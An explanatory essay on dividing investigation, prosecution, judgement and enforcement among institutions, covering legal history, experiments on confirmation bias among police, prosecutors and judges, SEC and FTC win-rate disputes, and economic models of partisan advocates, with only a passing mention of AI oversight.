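# Separating investigation, prosecution, judgement and enforcement in institutions, and in the oversight of AI

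## The four functions and how they came to be divided

Punishing or restraining someone involves four jobs: finding out what happened, deciding whether to accuse, judging the accusation and carrying out the result. Separation of functions means giving these jobs to different people or bodies. Criminal justice systems divide them among police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. Many regulators do most of them themselves; the European Commission, for example, investigates companies for breaches of competition law and then decides the cases. Lawyers have argued over such arrangements since at least the seventeenth century. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies must decide who should inspect, accuse and restrain both AI systems and their developers.

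### One case, four jobs

Suppose a worker at a metal-stamping factory complains that a press has lost its safety guard. The first job is investigation, which means finding out what happened and includes the power to inspect, question and demand documents. An inspector starts with the complaint and a legal right to enter, and ends with a file of photographs, maintenance records and interview notes. Operators may lose fingers if she overlooks the missing guard, and the owner may later be penalised if she records a fault that was never there. Even an inspection done correctly may stop production for a morning.

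Charging, or prosecution, means deciding whether to accuse someone of a violation and, if so, presenting the case against them. A prosecutor compares the file with the safety rules and either closes it or issues a written charge that names the rule, the date and the alleged facts. An owner who faces a groundless charge must pay lawyers and may lose customers, whatever the verdict. If the prosecutor wrongly closes the file, the operators remain in danger and competitors who paid for their guards are at a disadvantage. Hardly anyone outside the prosecutor's office will learn of that mistake, because no hearing follows.

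The next function is adjudication, which means deciding whether the prosecutor has proved the accusation and what follows from it. The judge, who may sit in a court or tribunal or hold another official title, considers the charge, the evidence and the owner's answer, then issues a reasoned finding, in this case a breach and a fine of £20,000. A mistaken finding of breach harms the owner and, if the fine is heavy enough, his employees, while a mistaken acquittal harms the operators and workers in other factories whose owners read the decision as permission.

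Enforcement is carrying out the decision. An official receives the order and collects the fine, or seizes property if the owner will not pay. She can make mistakes, such as collecting from the wrong company or shutting the whole plant when the order covered one press. If she does nothing, the work of the inspector, the prosecutor and the judge is wasted. US agencies often call their investigators and prosecutors "enforcement staff", which makes it easy to overlook the separate job of collecting the fine.

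The judge learns about the press mostly from the inspector's file, and the collector sees only the judge's order, so one official's errors can pass to the next. Each handover is a chance to catch an earlier mistake, but also a chance to lose something the previous official knew. Much of the dispute about separation is over which happens more often.

In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason for keeping the steps distinct that does not depend on error. He describes a similar sequence that begins with law-making: legislators write a rule, agencies publicise it and plan inspections, someone alleges a breach, a court hears argument, and officials carry out the order. He counts ten stages, though he attaches no weight to the number. He values the sequence because it gives the person subject to the rule several chances to answer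 back. He uses the example of a nobleman who had his servants beat Voltaire. Even if Voltaire had deserved it, Waldron argues, we would want a statute first, then a hearing, then a formal decision on how and when to carry out the sentence. This argument supports separate steps but does not yet show that different people must take them.

### No one may judge their own cause

The classic argument for giving the functions to separate people is the maxim that no one may be a judge in their own cause, which English lawyers took from Roman law. Its most famous English application is the case of Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine who practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. Under a royal charter that Parliament had confirmed, the College elected four censors each year to supervise the city's physicians and punish their offences. The censors examined Bonham,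 found him unfit and fined him 100 shillings. When he told them he would keep practising without their permission, they sent him to prison, and he sued over seven days of imprisonment.

In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, ruled for Bonham. Most of his reasons concern the wording of the charter, which let the censors imprison doctors for treating patients badly but set only a fixed monthly penalty for unlicensed practice. But his fourth reason was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once, meaning that they could not pass sentence, issue the summons and also take half of the forfeiture. Coke added that when an Act of Parliament offends "common right and reason", the common law will treat it as void.

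It is unclear how much law this made. Orth points out in *Did Sir Edward Coke Mean What He Said?* (1999) that Coke's remark about the fine was technically dictum, a comment that did not decide the case, because Bonham was challenging his imprisonment. Chief Justice Holt endorsed the remark in 1701. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century writer on English law, retreated from it. He held that courts should assume a general grant of judicial power does not cover the holder's own disputes, but that no court could stop Parliament if it plainly said otherwise. The maxim recovered its force in the United States, where courts can strike down statutes. According to Orth, the Supreme Court cited Bonham's case in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) when it voided a law that let a judge keep part of the fines he imposed.

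Both Coke's censors and the Ohio judge stood to gain money. A salaried factory inspector who also decides the case does not, so applying the maxim to her assumes that accusing someone gives her a stake in the verdict, much as a share of the fine would. American law does not treat that assumption as a constitutional rule. *Separation of Functions* (1984), an article on the US energy regulator, states that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, does not forbid a single agency from investigating, prosecuting and judging.

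### Two neighbouring ideas

Dividing the four functions is a narrower matter than the separation of powers that Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French jurist, made famous. He divided government into legislature, executive and judiciary. In his scheme, investigation, prosecution and enforcement all belong to the executive, and only judgement belongs to the judiciary. A country could therefore follow this scheme fully while one official inspected a factory, charged its owner and seized his bank account, as long as a court decided the case before the seizure. Conversely, a commission that writes rules, prosecutes and judges violates the scheme, yet it may keep its prosecutors well separated from the people who decide its cases.

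Montesquieu also explains less than his reputation suggests about why separation matters. Waldron finds that he mostly asserted that uniting the powers brings tyranny, and offered tautologies instead of reasons. Waldron's charitable reading is that Montesquieu feared rulers who no longer notice the difference between judging and punishing, like the pasha in his caricature of Turkey who has the disputing parties beaten and sends them home. For modern agencies, Strauss's *The Place of Agencies in Government* proposes dropping the three rigid compartments below the very top of government, and instead asking how each agency separates its functions and who can check it.

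Governments also sometimes separate the promotion of an industry from its regulation. The US Congress did so for nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed and licensed reactors, and moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reform addressed the conflict between building more reactors and making them safer, but it left the new commission to inspect plants, propose penalties and, through its own hearing boards, rule on challenges to those penalties. Combined goals do not always call for a split. The OECD secretariat's *Key points of the Roundtables on Changes in Institutional Design* (2016), which concerns competition authorities with additional duties, advises governments to ask how often the goals will clash in practice, and whether one institution or two in regular contact would resolve the clashes better.

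### Accusers, inquisitors and the code of 1808

Criminal courts faced the problem of combined roles long before regulators existed. In accusatorial procedure, a party, originally the victim or the victim's family, brings the charge and the proof, and a passive judge decides between the two sides. Its weakness is that no case begins without an accuser. In parts of medieval Europe, an accuser whose case failed could be punished, so a poor or frightened victim had good reason to stay silent.

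Inquisitorial procedure solves this by making it an official's duty to pursue crime. The official opens the inquiry on his own initiative, questions the witnesses and the accused, and decides the case. The churchmen who developed the procedure saw that this could make him both accuser and judge. The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 allowed a superior to inquire into a cleric's misconduct on the basis of persistent public rumour, and reasoned that the rumour took the accuser's place, leaving the superior only as judge. This was a fiction, since the superior also decided whether the rumour was persistent enough.

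In France before the Revolution, judges could open criminal cases on their own initiative, and lawyers had a saying that every judge is a public prosecutor. The revolutionaries introduced English-style juries in 1791. Napoleon's 1808 code of criminal procedure combined elements of both systems. A public prosecutor brought the charge, an examining magistrate investigated in writing and largely in secret, and other judges, with a jury for the gravest crimes, tried the case in public. Much of continental Europe adopted this system. Countries now called inquisitorial therefore also divide the functions. They differ from accusatorial ones mainly in who gathers the evidence, an official or two competing parties, and in how active the trial judge is.

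### The American commissions and their critics

While European criminal courts were separating these functions, the United States began to combine them again in business regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, in 1887, and over the next fifty years it set up more than a dozen independent commissions for fields such as banking and radio. Many were combined-function agencies, which investigate, charge and adjudicate the same cases. Barkow writes in *Separation of powers and the criminal law* that supporters of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal defended these agencies in the 1930s by arguing that strict separation left government too slow to deal with social and economic ills, and that other safeguards, such as fixed procedures and court review, could provide protection instead.

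The best-known attack on the commissions came from inside Roosevelt's own administration. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the president convened a committee in 1936 to study the organisation of the executive branch, and chose the political scientist Louis Brownlow to lead it. The Brownlow Committee, formally the President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937), objected that nobody controlled the commissions, which made them a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. It also objected that the same men had to serve as both prosecutors and judges, which it believed damaged fairness and public confidence in that fairness. The Committee thought people would suspect each ruling of merely rationalising the findings that the commission, "in the role of prosecutor, presented to itself".

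The Committee wanted to place each regulator inside a government department and divide it into an administrative section and a judicial section. The administrative section, answerable to the president, would write rules, investigate complaints, start proceedings and prepare the formal record. The judicial section would decide the cases. Its members would serve long, staggered terms, the president could remove them only for causes named in the statute, and they would share with the department only support services such as budgeting and personnel. Where routine cases were numerous, the administrative section would decide them first, and the judicial section would hear appeals on questions of law. The Committee presented this as a familiar idea and pointed to the Customs Court and the Board of Tax Appeals, which already decided cases that administrators brought to them.

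The report contains little evidence of bias. The President's Committee on Administrative Management argued from structure and suspicion, counted no unfair rulings, and dismissed the reply that the commissions had been honest and competent. It took the fact that commissioners already spent most of their time deciding cases on records prepared by their staff as proof that the reform would be easy, but this equally suggests that the commissioners were less like prosecutors than critics claimed. The plan was also incomplete, because the judicial section would have worked from the administrative section's record and findings, so investigators would still have chosen much of what the judges saw. The Committee also wanted to bring everything non-judicial under the president's control.

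Congress did not adopt the plan. In 1946 it passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which left the commissions whole but, as *Separation of Functions* explains, restricted the role of certain staff below the agency heads.

### What each side claims

The Committee's two charges, unfair judgement and lost confidence, are half of the usual case for separation. The first concern is that someone who has built a case will read the evidence in its favour. *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function*, an analysis of European competition law, treats this as a question of accuracy and compares the European Commission with the US Department of Justice, which must persuade a federal court. Public confidence needs separate evidence, because people may trust a divided system more even if its decisions are the same.

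Supporters also expect separation to restrain abuse and improve skill. An official with a grudge against the factory owner cannot ruin him without winning over other officials. This safeguard depends on those officials being independent, and Waldron notes that party loyalty can undo a separation that looks complete on paper. Inspecting a press and weighing contested testimony take different skills, and Waldron argues that bringing the concerns of one job into the other contaminates it.

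The main objections are cost and delay. A second institution needs its own staff, who must learn each case afresh. Martinez and Tavares de Araujo (2014), in *Decision-Making Powers and Institutional Design in Competition Cases*, report both benefits and losses of efficiency and productivity from dividing prosecution and adjudication in Brazil's competition system. Expertise can also be lost when a case changes hands, if the judge has no engineer nearby to explain how a press guard works. Responsibility is harder to measure when it is divided. If the dangerous press stays in use, the inspector can blame the prosecutor, who can blame the court. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of absolute sovereignty, held an extreme version of this view, writing that nothing would get done if one person had the power to judge and another the power to execute the judgement.

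The balance need not be the same in every setting. Barkow argues that criminal cases call for the strictest separation, because the accused may lose liberty or life and US federal prosecutors face few of the procedural limits that bind agencies. The balance may also depend on which functions are being separated. Separating the inspector from the prosecutor probably loses more shared knowledge, and adds less impartiality, than separating the prosecutor from the judge.

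### How far apart

Separation comes in degrees, and in its weakest form one person performs several functions but keeps them distinct. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. Waldron describes how such a judge would give himself the directions he would have given jurors, then make findings of fact, and then turn to the sentence. Waldron values this discipline but doubts that it is enough, since a person who holds every power can easily start mixing them again.

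The next step is to use different people. One official inspects the factory and a colleague decides the case, under rules that keep the investigating and prosecuting staff away from the deciding staff. This is internal separation, but both groups may still answer to the same chief, who may badly want a conviction. Moving the deciders into a separate office with its own head and secure tenure weakens the chief's influence, as the Brownlow Committee intended for its judicial section. Whoever sets the office's budget still keeps some leverage.

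A government can go further and divide the functions between different institutions. The agency may have to prove its case in an ordinary court or a specialised tribunal. In the split-enforcement model, one agency makes the rules and prosecutes while a separate agency adjudicates. Using separate institutions gives the judge the most distance from the accuser, but the complaints about cost and lost expertise are also strongest here.

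Later review leaves the combined agency in place and lets a court correct its decisions. How much this helps depends on what the court may re-examine. The Brownlow Committee objected that courts could review only the legality of what the commissions did. Full-jurisdiction review lets a court re-examine the facts, the law and the penalty. Wils, in *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, argues that the European Court of Human Rights' reading of the right to a fair trial gives no ground for abandoning a system in which the European Commission investigates and makes the first decision. He has worked for the Commission, which is relevant when weighing his view. Review also has drawbacks for the factory owner, because it comes after the first decision and he must be able to afford the appeal.

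Governments can combine these forms, and an authority's legal form may not show how independent it is. The OECD distinguishes legal independence from independence in practice. An authority with every statutory safeguard may still give in to ministers who ignore those safeguards, while one inside a ministry may decide freely because the government customarily leaves it alone.

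## Does having accused someone bias the judgement? The evidence

The Brownlow Committee suspected that commissioners who had approved a charge would rationalise it when they came to judge the case, but it never tested this. Psychologists have since tested something close to it on police officers, prosecutors and judges, and lawyers have counted how often agencies win before their own adjudicators. The experiments mostly support the committee's suspicion, with exceptions that matter for the design of institutions. Both sides of the debate have drawn much stronger conclusions from the win counts than the counts justify.

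### From hypothesis to commitment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of a view already formed. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the metal press without a guard, one official both approves the charge and decides the case. She reads the inspector's file, suspects that the owner removed the guard to speed up production, and commits herself to that view by signing the charge. Months later she sees the entry "guard off, 14.00" in a maintenance log. It could mean that a fitter took the guard off for an hour to clean the press, or that the owner took it off for good. Because she already suspects the owner, she reads it as further proof, which makes her more confident when she reaches the next ambiguous document. She may also stop asking for documents that could clear the owner.

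An official can have this bias even if she gains nothing from the verdict. A fixed salary removes a financial interest like that of the Ohio judge in *Tumey*, and secure tenure weakens a career interest. Neither reduces confirmation bias, because the official sincerely believes she is being fair.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the bias, and the cause affects whether separation would help. *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018) sets out the rival accounts. On the cognitive account, people cannot hold two hypotheses in working memory at once, so they test only the one they have. On the motivational account, people defend their earlier decisions to protect their self-esteem. On the social account, people reason mainly to convince others that they are right. If the cause is self-esteem, giving the case to a colleague should help, because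 the colleague has no earlier decision to defend, but if it is limited working memory, a colleague who receives the hypothesis along with the file may do no better.

### Naming a suspect and apprehending one

Stating a hypothesis can be enough to bias later judgement. O'Brien and Ellsworth gave people a police file and asked them halfway through who they thought the murderer was. According to the Overcoming Bias post *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, practically everyone named the obvious suspect, and they still tended to suspect him after the second half of the file introduced a stronger one. O'Brien's experiments also looked at what students remembered, how they interpreted ambiguous evidence and which lines of inquiry they chose. Students who had named a suspect early leaned towards confirming that person's guilt.

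Lidén and her colleagues studied a more serious commitment, the decision whether to apprehend a suspect. Sixty Swedish police officers each read twelve short scenarios modelled on real cases. The officer made the decision in four of them, a colleague had already made it in another four, and a prosecutor had made it in the rest. The officers then wrote six questions for the interrogation, chose six more from a ready-made list, and rated how far they believed the suspect's denial or confession. Raters who knew neither the decision nor who had made it scored the written questions from 1 (assumes innocence) to 7 (assumes guilt), with 4 as neutral.

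Apprehended suspects faced questions that averaged 5.23, against 4.42 for suspects left at liberty. The effect size was r = .59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and psychologists usually call anything above .5 large. The averages also show what happened when someone else had made the decision:

| Who decided whether to apprehend | Suspect apprehended | Suspect not apprehended | Gap |
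|---|---|---|---|
| The interrogating officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 1.08 |
| A police colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 0.70 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 0.65 |

The gap was more than a third smaller when someone else had decided whether to apprehend the suspect (the statistical interaction was r = .25). Most of the narrowing came from the suspects who stayed free, because officers who had let a suspect go themselves asked milder questions than officers who had heard that someone else had done so. Officers treated apprehended suspects much the same whether or not they had made the decision themselves.

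The ratings of the suspects' statements look more favourable to separation. Officers who had made the decision themselves rated the statements of suspects they had apprehended at 2.83 out of 7 on average, and those of suspects they had not apprehended at 3.66. When a colleague had decided, the averages were almost the same, at 3.22 and 3.30. Officers who had not made the decision were therefore more even-handed in whether they believed the suspect, but they were not much gentler in questioning him.

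### Prosecutors and judges

Professional training seems to offer some protection against this bias, at least until prosecutors press charges. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, gave forty Swedish prosecutors eight scenarios in which they or a colleague had decided whether to arrest a suspect. The prosecutors judged the suspect's statement and some new, ambiguous evidence, then decided whether to charge. Their assessments were reasonably balanced up to and including the charging decision, but shifted towards confirming guilt after they pressed charges. Sixty law and psychology students who did the same exercise leaned towards guilt at every stage when the suspect was under arrest.

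The timing of this shift is a problem for combined-function agencies, whose heads approve a charge and later judge it. But distorted belief may not explain all of the shift, because arguing for the charge is part of a prosecutor's job once they have charged someone. An agency head who returns to the case as a judge has a different job, and these prosecutors never had to change roles in that way.

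In the experiment closest to the Brownlow Committee's worry, the same three researchers asked 64 Swedish judges to read eight scenarios. In each, the judges either decided themselves whether to detain the defendant before trial or learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the evidence and gave a verdict. The judges considered detained defendants less trustworthy overall. They also rated the evidence of guilt as stronger, and were more likely to convict, when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had ordered it.

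This is good evidence for changing judges between detention and trial, but the comparison has a weakness. A judge who detains a defendant has presumably found the evidence strong and may convict for the same reason, while a judge who hears of a colleague's order may have found the same evidence weak. Some of the difference could therefore come from judges holding a consistent view of the evidence rather than from bias. Researchers cannot easily remove this problem, because they cannot randomly assign which decision a person freely makes. In the police experiment, Lidén and colleagues looked for such self-selection in additional analyses and found no evidence of it.

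Judges can also err without having already taken a position. In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding* (2020), researchers gave 105 Dutch criminal judges a case file and found that irrelevant background information affected both their verdicts and how strongly they preferred further investigation that would confirm guilt. Assigning the decision to a new judge doesn't prevent this if the new judge sees the same irrelevant information.

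### What reduced the bias

Changing the decision-maker probably helped the judges more than changing their working method would have. The Swedish researchers tested a change of method on 80 law students, some of whom rated each piece of evidence separately before assessing the whole. These students considered the total evidence weaker than did those who assessed it only as a whole, but their verdicts were no different.

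For police officers the order was reversed. The difference almost disappeared when they chose questions from the ready-made list: they picked an average of 2.16 guilt-presuming questions out of six for apprehended suspects and 2.12 for the others. Lidén and colleagues concluded that reducing the interrogator's mental load was more promising than bringing in a different interrogator. The two results need not conflict. Writing neutral questions while thinking through a case is hard, and a list removes part of that work, but a judge reaching a verdict must still decide what the evidence shows.

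How independently a newcomer judges a case depends on what they already know about it. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked independent crime analysts to review a realistic criminal investigation. Those who knew the investigating team's working hypothesis were influenced by it, even though they had not helped form it. A new judge who begins with the prosecutor's summary is in a similar position.

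When O'Brien asked students to explain how their chosen suspect might be innocent and to produce counter-arguments, they were no more biased than students who had never named a suspect. Asking them to name two more suspects had no such effect. Telling them they would have to answer for the quality of their process also made no difference, and expecting to have to persuade someone else made the bias worse. This last finding gives some support to separating investigators from the people who will present the case.

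*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which tested quick remedies. Some of the 293 participants were encouraged to concentrate on the evidence instead of a particular suspect, others to try to disprove their beliefs, and others to do both. None of these groups judged an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. The paper suggests that the instructions were too brief, and that longer, structured procedures might do better. Dutch police forces have tried something similar by appointing colleagues to challenge the investigating team. Salet and Terpstra (2014), who studied case files and interviewed those involved, found that this had a subtle influence on investigations but did not radically change their direction.

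### The SEC before its own judges

Outside the laboratory, the best-known figures come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC can bring many of its cases either in federal court or before its own administrative law judges. These judges are agency officials who make the first decision and have some protection from the agency's control. Congress widened the SEC's choice between the two in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had won 90% of its trials before these judges in one year and 100% in the next, compared with 75% and 63% in court. The American Bankruptcy Institute relayed a later update, which gave rates of 86% before the judges and 70% in court for the five years to September 2015.

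Defendants cited these figures in lawsuits, a federal judge quoted them in a speech, and members of Congress relied on them when they introduced two bills. Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, then examined every enforcement action the SEC had filed over nine years, against 10,967 defendants. She found that the SEC won 90% of the cases decided by its own judges and 88% of those decided by federal judges.

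Velikonja attributes the Journal's larger gap to its leaving out summary judgments, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Most of the SEC cases that judges decide end this way. The mix of cases also differed. The SEC does worse in insider trading and accounting fraud cases in either forum, and it takes them to its own judges less often, which makes federal courts look tougher on the SEC than they are. Trial results also vary a good deal over time. The SEC lost against nine of fourteen defendants at trial between October 2013 and January 2014, and against three of thirty-five over the next two years.

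Two other inquiries cleared the judges. According to the law firm Burr, the SEC's inspector general reported in January 2016 that he had found no evidence to substantiate a retired administrative law judge's allegations. Zaring read five years of the judges' opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs* and concluded that they were unbiased. He also submitted this finding to the Supreme Court in a brief. Neither source is neutral, because an inspector general works inside the agency and Zaring was arguing a case, but their conclusions agree with Velikonja's count.

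Even a clear gap would have shown little about confirmation bias, because the SEC's commissioners, not its administrative law judges, approve the charges. If these judges favoured the agency, the likelier causes would be its rules of procedure or loyalty to their employer. To study people who accuse and then judge, researchers have to look at the commissioners.

### Why success rates prove little

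Velikonja argues that case outcomes cannot show whether the choice of forum is harmless, because the SEC chooses which cases to bring and where, and defendants choose whether to settle.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large the distortion can be. An agency investigates 100 companies. Thirty cases are conclusive, and any judge would find a breach in all of them. Thirty are doubtful, and a fair judge would find a breach in 15. Forty are weak, and a fair judge would find a breach in four. A biased judge also finds a breach in every conclusive case, but finds one in 24 of the doubtful cases.

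| Judge | What the agency charges | What settles | Cases judged | Agency wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Everything | Nothing | 100 | 49 | 49% |
| Fair | Conclusive and doubtful cases | Nothing | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Fair | Conclusive and doubtful cases | The conclusive cases | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Biased | Conclusive and doubtful cases | The conclusive cases | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Fair | Conclusive cases only | Nothing | 30 | 30 | 100% |

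With a fair judge, the agency wins between 49% and 100% of its cases, depending on what other people do before the hearing. The biased judge finds against nine companies that a fair judge would have cleared, but the agency still wins less often with him than with a fair judge who hears only conclusive cases.

Settlement is common enough for this to matter. In *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution*, Asimow (2023) found that 30% to 95% of charged cases at five US agencies settle before a hearing, depending on the agency. The cases that reach a hearing are a small and unusual sample. An agency's reputation for bias can distort the sample further, because a company that expects to lose at the hearing may settle a case it deserved to win.

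### Does the FTC ever lose before itself?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, provides a more direct test. Its commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint and later decide the case on appeal from an administrative law judge. Joshua Wright, a former commissioner, wrote in 2016 that the FTC had ruled for itself in every case for three decades. *It's Time for Federal Agency Enforcement Reform* (Ray, 2022), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the same claim about the previous 25 years and added that the commissioners had imposed penalties even where their own administrative law judge had found for the company.

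Wright's version is wrong. According to Asimow, Maureen Ohlhausen, a serving commissioner at the time, examined all 145 cases that the commissioners decided between 1977 and 2016 and found that they had dismissed 40% of the competition cases and 9% of the consumer protection cases. Ray's claim, which covers a shorter period, is easier to defend. Nicole Durkin, who counted only competition cases dismissed on their merits, found that the commissioners dismissed 38% in the 1980s, 18% in the 1990s and none from 2000 to 2011. By then the commissioners were deciding far fewer cases, and federal courts were upholding more of their decisions. Asimow reports from Ohlhausen's study that the commissioners were also selecting cases more rigorously. The lack of dismissals could therefore be due to better selection or to bias.

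Ray's point about overruled judges is stronger, because the administrative law judge had heard the same evidence and decided the opposite way. Still, commissioners may overrule a judge on a point of law or policy, and a judge's ruling for the agency would get less attention.

A better method is to compare cases in which the same people accused and judged with cases in which they did not, as Ohlhausen did. Commissioners dismissed 33% of cases when the same majority had authorised the complaint and decided the case, and 27% when the majority had changed. Bias should have produced the opposite pattern, but the sample is small. If the 145 cases divided about evenly between the two groups, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, and only a gap of around fifteen would be hard to attribute to chance. The study makes a very strong bias unlikely but does not rule out a moderate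 one.

Durkin, by contrast, found that the FTC won more often when at least three of the commissioners who made the final decision had also taken part in the decision to charge. However, most of the dismissals she found were in cases that the FTC had brought under a president of one party and decided under a president of the other. New commissioners from another party may dismiss a case because they dislike the policy behind it, so her result could have little to do with the old commissioners' attachment to their charges.

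### Why Asimow doubts the problem is serious

Asimow distinguishes confirmation bias from what he calls institutional bias, the tendency of agency heads to believe in firmly enforcing the law they are responsible for and to support their staff's hard work. Institutional bias would affect even commissioners who had never seen the charge. Asimow gives several reasons to think that confirmation bias adds little to this.

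Commissioners can approve a charge if they find reason to believe that a violation occurred, but to rule against the company they must find that the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. They also know that the staff's case for charging was one-sided. By the final decision, they have an administrative law judge's reasoned opinion and the record of a hearing in which the company could challenge witnesses. The law requires them to decide on that record alone.

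These are real differences, but the Swedish experiments weaken the argument from the standard of proof. Detaining someone also requires less proof than convicting them, and judges who had ordered detention were still more inclined to convict. The hearing is a better safeguard, since no participant in the experiments heard two opposing lawyers. But it does not fully answer one of Asimow's own concerns, that commissioners may remember private conversations with staff that never entered the record. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, such conversations can go on for years during an investigation.

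He also argues that the same people seldom both approve a charge and judge it, because most cases settle and agency heads have usually changed in the years between charge and judgement. Turnover is probably his strongest point, but it helps only because it happens to provide the separation that critics want, and it doesn't protect a company whose case moves quickly. The settlement argument is weaker, because companies consider how the commissioners would rule when they settle.

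Asimow also interviewed former agency heads, former staff, professors and defence lawyers. Most of the former heads said they knew about confirmation bias but did not think it had affected them. Some could barely remember the meetings where they had approved the charges. One FTC interviewee pointed out that ignoring the evidence from the hearing would risk disaster when a court reviewed the decision. Others had found the double role uncomfortable, or admitted that it looked bad. Some former staff thought the problem was serious, but others who now defend companies against the agencies did not.

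Asimow puts little weight on any of this, because nobody likes to admit to bias and the staff could not know what the commissioners were thinking. The police experiment gives another reason for caution. About half of the officers guessed that the researchers were studying objectivity or bias, and their guesses made no significant difference to the questions they asked. The defence lawyers' lack of concern is perhaps stronger evidence, since they would have an interest in complaining.

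### From the laboratory to the institution

The findings apply most reliably to institutions that resemble the experiment, such as a court where one judge orders a defendant's detention and soon afterwards, sitting alone, tries the same defendant on much the same file. The evidence gives such a court good reason to assign a different judge to the trial, particularly if one is available.

Members of a commission decide as a group, often years after approving the charge, after hearing lawyers on both sides, and knowing that a court may review the decision. These conditions probably weaken the effect that Lidén and her colleagues measured. But commissioners, unlike participants in an experiment, may have announced the accusation in a press release and spent public money pursuing it, and may be embarrassed if it fails, which could strengthen the bias. Nobody has measured how these influences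 balance, and the FTC figures are too few and too affected by politics to settle the question. A moderate bias among agency heads is plausible but unproven, so a reformer who wants to divide a commission to make its judgements more accurate is relying partly on inference from other settings.

The experiments also suggest that a new adjudicator is only part of the remedy. Crime analysts from outside an investigation were still influenced by the investigators' theory, and police officers questioned apprehended suspects in much the same way regardless of who had decided to apprehend them. An agency that appoints a separate judge but gives her the prosecutor's account to read first may keep much of the bias it meant to remove.

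## What separation gains and costs: models of incentives and errors

Dividing the functions can matter even when no official is biased. Economists have modelled investigators who weigh evidence perfectly but search only as hard as their rewards justify, and regulators who will hide what they know if paid. In both models, dividing the work is better, though not necessarily between accuser and judge. The case for a chain of separate checks also depends on how many innocent people it protects and how many guilty people it lets go, which simple arithmetic can show.

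### Why one investigator stops halfway

Courts try to find the truth, yet they rely on prosecutors and defence lawyers whose job is to argue for one side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offer an economic reason for this arrangement in *Advocates*. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend their model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

A decision-maker must choose between decision A, decision B and the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. She wants A if only the reason for A exists, B if only the reason for B exists, and the status quo if both exist or neither does. Searching for one of these reasons takes an investigator effort worth K. Each reason exists with probability α. If it exists, a search for it finds proof with probability q, so each search succeeds with probability x = αq.

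In the factory example, suppose the owner has admitted that the guard was missing, and only the size of the fine is undecided. The regulator will raise the standard £20,000 fine if the only new evidence is aggravating and lower it if the only new evidence is mitigating. If both kinds turn up, or neither, the fine stays at £20,000.

The regulator cannot check how hard an investigator searched. She can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract that pays for it, because outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the information behind it. Pay must therefore depend on the decision. The model also assumes that pay cannot be negative and that investigators can neither forge nor conceal evidence.

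If the regulator hires one investigator, paying her when the fine stays the same is no use, because she could earn that money by doing nothing. So the regulator offers a bonus, w, if the fine changes in either direction. Searching one side changes the fine with probability x. Searching both sides changes it with probability 2x(1 − x), because two successful searches cancel out. The investigator will search the second side only if the extra expected pay covers the extra effort:

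[2x(1 − x) − x]w ≥ K, which simplifies to x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

When x is one half or more, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so no bonus is large enough. If an investigator already has aggravating evidence, finding mitigating evidence as well can only lose her the bonus.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays one only if the fine goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each is paid if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens with probability x(1 − x). She will search if x(1 − x)w ≥ K, which always holds if the bonus w is large enough. The smallest such bonus gives each advocate an expected payment of exactly K, so the regulator pays only for her effort.

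Two advocates can cost much less than one investigator, even where one investigator would do the job. If a search costs £1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, a single investigator needs a bonus of £12,500 and collects it 48% of the time, for an expected cost of £6,000. Two advocates need bonuses of about £4,170 each, and each wins 24% of the time, for a total expected cost of £2,000.

Few inspectors earn a bonus for each decision, but their promotions and reputations can depend on visible results, and a search that leaves the fine unchanged produces few of those. If a supervisor could recognise and reward a thorough file, one investigator might be enough. Even then, partisan agents may be cheaper to hire than impartial ones. *Partisan Advocates* finds this in a model where contracts can depend on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision.

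The model has a different person search for evidence on each side and assumes a neutral decision-maker. It gives no reason to separate the inspector from the prosecutor, and a regulator pursuing a rich company is already opposed by the company's lawyers. The danger is greater when nobody is searching for evidence on one side, for example when a small factory owner cannot afford a lawyer, or when a prosecutor is about to drop a complaint and the injured workers have no say.

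### Judging between partisans

When two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and can only restore the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision-maker must then also pay the second advocate when the status quo is kept, or she will stop searching. But an advocate may then collect this payment without having done anything, so both advocates earn more than is needed to compensate them for their effort.

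This surplus disappears if the advocates search one after the other, much as the defence follows the prosecution at a trial, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first found. But the decision then takes longer or, if time is short, rests on less evidence.

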